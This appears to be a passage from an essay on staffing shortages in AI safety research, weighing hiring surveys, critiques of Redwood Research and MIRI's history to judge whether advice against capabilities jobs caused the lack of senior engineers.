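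Kmett's background suited the work. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that its researchers weren't particularly focused on deep neural networks, and that those with programming backgrounds tended to be interested in type theory, formal logic or probability. They hoped to build alignable AI on foundations other than gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train nearly all modern models.

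In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that this project had largely failed. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Missing skills could have contributed to poor execution, though he didn't mention any. Experience of training large models would probably have helped little, since the project was meant to avoid the methods behind them.

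The project may still have left the field with less expertise. Several of the staff left when MIRI changed direction in 2020, the year GPT-3 made experiments on language models much more useful. They probably had little practice with such models. The technical field had about 50 people then, so eight or nine recruits would have been a noticeable share of it. But they missed that practice because they took a safety job at MIRI, and some might never have wanted to work at an AI company.

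### Many beginners, few people to lead them

In 2023 a founder of Apollo Research, then a new safety organisation, complained that the field was wasting talent. Apollo's first hiring round was still open, and the founder thought the applicants so far could probably staff a handful of new organisations. Many of them already worked at companies like Google or Meta, or could have got jobs there.

The founder guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The lower figure counts those who could do useful work within a month, and the higher one includes people who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. The founder admitted that these were guesses by someone who had just started an organisation and was arguing for more of them. Even so, the founder and Redwood's critics could both be right, because the critics were describing a lack of leaders and Apollo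 had too many people who needed leading.

MATS found much the same in 31 interviews in early 2024. Most organisations wanted "iterators", MATS's term for people who can run one experiment after another and learn quickly from the results. Fewer wanted people whose main strength was new theories, and one interviewee said there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Safety teams at frontier companies particularly wanted experienced iterators with a strong machine learning background.

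The MATS findings are the best evidence that the field lacked people with practical skill. MATS noted that nearly all iterators had first proved themselves outside AI safety, often as engineers in industry or at universities. People hired from outside the field could need six months or more to learn what else the work required. A job at a frontier company would have been good preparation, but it was one of several routes into the field.

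By the end of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed another 23 people for MATS, the main complaint was a lack of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can properly supervise only a few juniors, so organisations hire people who need hardly any supervision. This keeps out many people who could later have become supervisors.

Other surveys make engineers look even less like the main gap. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that the leaders he and Benjamin Todd surveyed had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* does describe an engineer those organisations would like to hire, someone who has written good code in a demanding job, for example at a big technology company or a fast-growing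 startup, and can make sound decisions about complex systems. An engineer could meet that standard without having worked on a frontier model.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) brings together about three years of such reports. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the roughly 600 people who worked on technical safety in 2025. It finds that the field still needs more senior researchers, research managers and probably information security specialists. It adds that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so the shortage isn't entirely one of technical skill.

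An unfilled job doesn't prove that nobody could do it. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, some organisations get hundreds of applications and still leave posts open for months, partly because they prefer an empty post to the wrong person. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the job. Another organisation put an applicant through eight stages over eight months. These examples mostly come from jobs outside research, but technical teams that have to be very selective may also wrongly reject capable applicants.

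### Did the shortage hold research back?

A shortage of engineering expertise probably slowed safety research at the frontier companies. Their safety teams told MATS in 2024 that they had a large backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. With more people experienced in designing and running experiments, they could have worked through both faster.

The critics estimated that Redwood's research could have been done for $4 million to $8 million over two years. They thought up to 30 percent of its spending had gone on expanding projects before it had a research plan it was confident in. They also thought a senior researcher, at $200,000 to $300,000, could have prevented some of the mistakes. They had heard that many projects in a programme for 30 to 50 junior people had failed for lack of mentoring. One more experienced leader might have improved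 Redwood's results, but another ten engineers would have needed mentoring too.

The critics gave no example of a method that failed on larger models, or that a company couldn't use, because its inventors had never worked on a frontier model. Such cases may exist, since outsiders often can't test their methods on the largest models, but then the problem would be lack of access as well as lack of skill.

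Outsiders also did good work with far less money than Redwood. The critics thought Redwood's best interpretability paper was no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers, or another by two PhD students. One of the independent researchers, Neel Nanda, had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, so he had learned at a frontier company, but in a safety job.

Nanda thought the comparison was unfair to Redwood. He said its work on causal scrubbing, a way to test whether an explanation of a model's inner workings is correct, had influenced other interpretability teams. Redwood, a nonprofit that critics thought too inexperienced, had also trained people whom other organisations hired. Someone at ARC Evals wrote that Redwood's programmes were its biggest single source of staff, supplying three employees and two people on trial. ARC Evals later became METR, an evaluator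 that frontier companies now work with.

### Other explanations for the shortage

Several things could have caused a shortage of expertise, and each would have produced a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Where the shortage should be worst | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against capabilities jobs | Knowledge of large training runs, especially at organisations close to MIRI, a few years after the warnings | Hiring people from training teams |
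| Too few jobs and managers | Senior posts, while organisations reject good beginners | More managers and more organisations |
| No access to leading models or computing power | Work that depends on a company's own systems | Letting skilled outsiders in |
| Company salaries | Nonprofits and universities, but not company safety teams | Higher pay |
| A preference for theory | Organisations that weren't looking for machine learning engineers | A change of research direction |
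| A young field | Experienced people of every kind, including managers and policy staff | Time |

A shortage of jobs and managers best fits the reports since 2023. It explains how Apollo could have too many good applicants while Redwood had too few senior researchers. But it doesn't explain why there were so few managers, so the advice may still have been an earlier cause.

Lack of access explains some of the rest. Teichman found that nobody outside the frontier companies can study how to make a deployed model safer, which is the kind of work Shah described. The companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for this work. But access alone wouldn't be enough for everyone. In 2024, MATS warned that many software developers would risk being overwhelmed by the code of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

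Pay mostly affects where experienced people work. According to Redwood's critics, its junior and mid-level research engineers earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $200,000 to $500,000 for similar engineers at for-profit companies and about $45,000 for a PhD student at Berkeley. Pay wasn't the whole problem, because in 2024 the companies' own safety teams had fewer experienced people than they wanted.

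The preference for theory fits MIRI well, and MIRI influenced people beyond its own staff. Redwood's critics recalled that between about 2015 and 2017, people at community workshops recommended MIRI's research largely because they trusted its researchers. The community as a whole switched to language models later. This could have deprived the field of several years of practice with machine learning even if nobody had ever objected to a job at OpenAI.

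MIRI was both cautious about capabilities and interested in theory, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. One clue is that Soares called Redwood one of the very best places to do alignment research based on machine learning, and said he was excited about its ability to carry out plans using modern techniques. He therefore had no general objection to safety researchers learning machine learning, but he did object to work that made frontier models more capable.

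The field's youth explains why its gaps are so varied. Advice to engineers can't have caused a shortage of chiefs of staff or Mandarin speakers. Long experience also takes time to build, and anyone who took up large-scale engineering when GPT-3 made it useful to safety researchers would have had less than three years' practice when the critique of Redwood came out.

If youth were the only cause, the shortage should have eased by now. It may have persisted partly because AI agents are raising the standard. Teichman heard that senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, so demand for experience may be growing as fast as supply.

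The advice is a weaker explanation for the shortage. If it were to blame, the shortage should have been worst at MIRI, but researchers there weren't looking for people who had trained large models. Redwood is a better test because it wanted machine learning skills and recruited almost entirely from effective altruists, and it did lack senior researchers. But it could have recruited elsewhere, and its critics say it had also dismissed some of its more experienced machine learning staff.

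A fairer test would compare two organisations that do similar work for similar pay, one that recruits from effective altruists and one that recruits from the wider machine learning field. If the advice mattered a lot, the first should have noticeably fewer people who have worked on frontier models. It would also help to survey managers on whether they would have hired a rejected applicant who had spent two years on a training team.

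### Could caution explain the missing senior people?

Even if most of this is true, there is still a good argument for blaming the advice. Engineers take years to become senior, so losing junior engineers now means having fewer managers later. An engineer who turned down a training job in 2022 might, if they had taken it, have four years' experience by now and be supervising others on a safety team.

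To estimate this effect roughly, suppose thirty engineers stayed away. If half of them would have moved to safety work, and a third of those would have become managers, the field would have lost five managers. If each could supervise five people, it would also have lost 25 places for juniors. That loss would matter to a field of about 600 people, but 25 places equals little more than 1 percent of the number of people who will finish fellowships this year.

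Caution can also make people learn less. MIRI's 2018 update said many of its researchers shied away from new ideas when they weren't yet sure whether those ideas might help someone build more powerful AI. Soares thought the avoided ideas might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. MIRI decided to keep most results private, so that researchers could explore ideas before worrying about whether they were dangerous. It expected this policy, which was separate from any advice about jobs, to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and it called the drawbacks of secrecy substantial.

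Joe Carlsmith, who called parts of the safety community "overly purist", holds this view at least about safety work. A commenter on LessWrong went further and recommended capabilities work to most junior people who wanted technical jobs. The commenter argued that safety had too few mentors and too little funding, that people learn faster when they can see whether something works, and that the skills carry over. But they preferred jobs building applications, and thought it seemed bad to join a company with a particularly poor safety culture that was explicitly trying to build AGI.

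Someone replied that their research on vision models had taught them very little that helped with language models, apart from general skills such as programming and debugging. This objection is weaker for the woman in the opening case, because her job would involve the same kind of model that safety researchers study.

A better explanation for the shortage of mentors comes from Apollo's founder, who thought that many of the people who could mentor newcomers already worked at the big AI companies. There they had computing power, excellent colleagues and high salaries, and little reason to take on many beginners. If more engineers had joined these companies, many would probably have stayed for the same reasons. Those who moved to a company's safety team could have helped with its backlog of experiments, but few would have gone on to run a nonprofit like Redwood.

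The timing is also evidence against the advice having caused the early shortages. Anthropic was short of engineers in 2021, before Habryka and Soares published their warnings and well before 80,000 Hours changed its default advice. Someone deterred from joining a lab by the 2022 warnings would otherwise have gained about a year's experience by the time the critics looked at Redwood, far too little to count as senior. By late 2025, when Teichman did his interviews, they could have gained more than three years, so the warnings may explain a little of the shortage he found.
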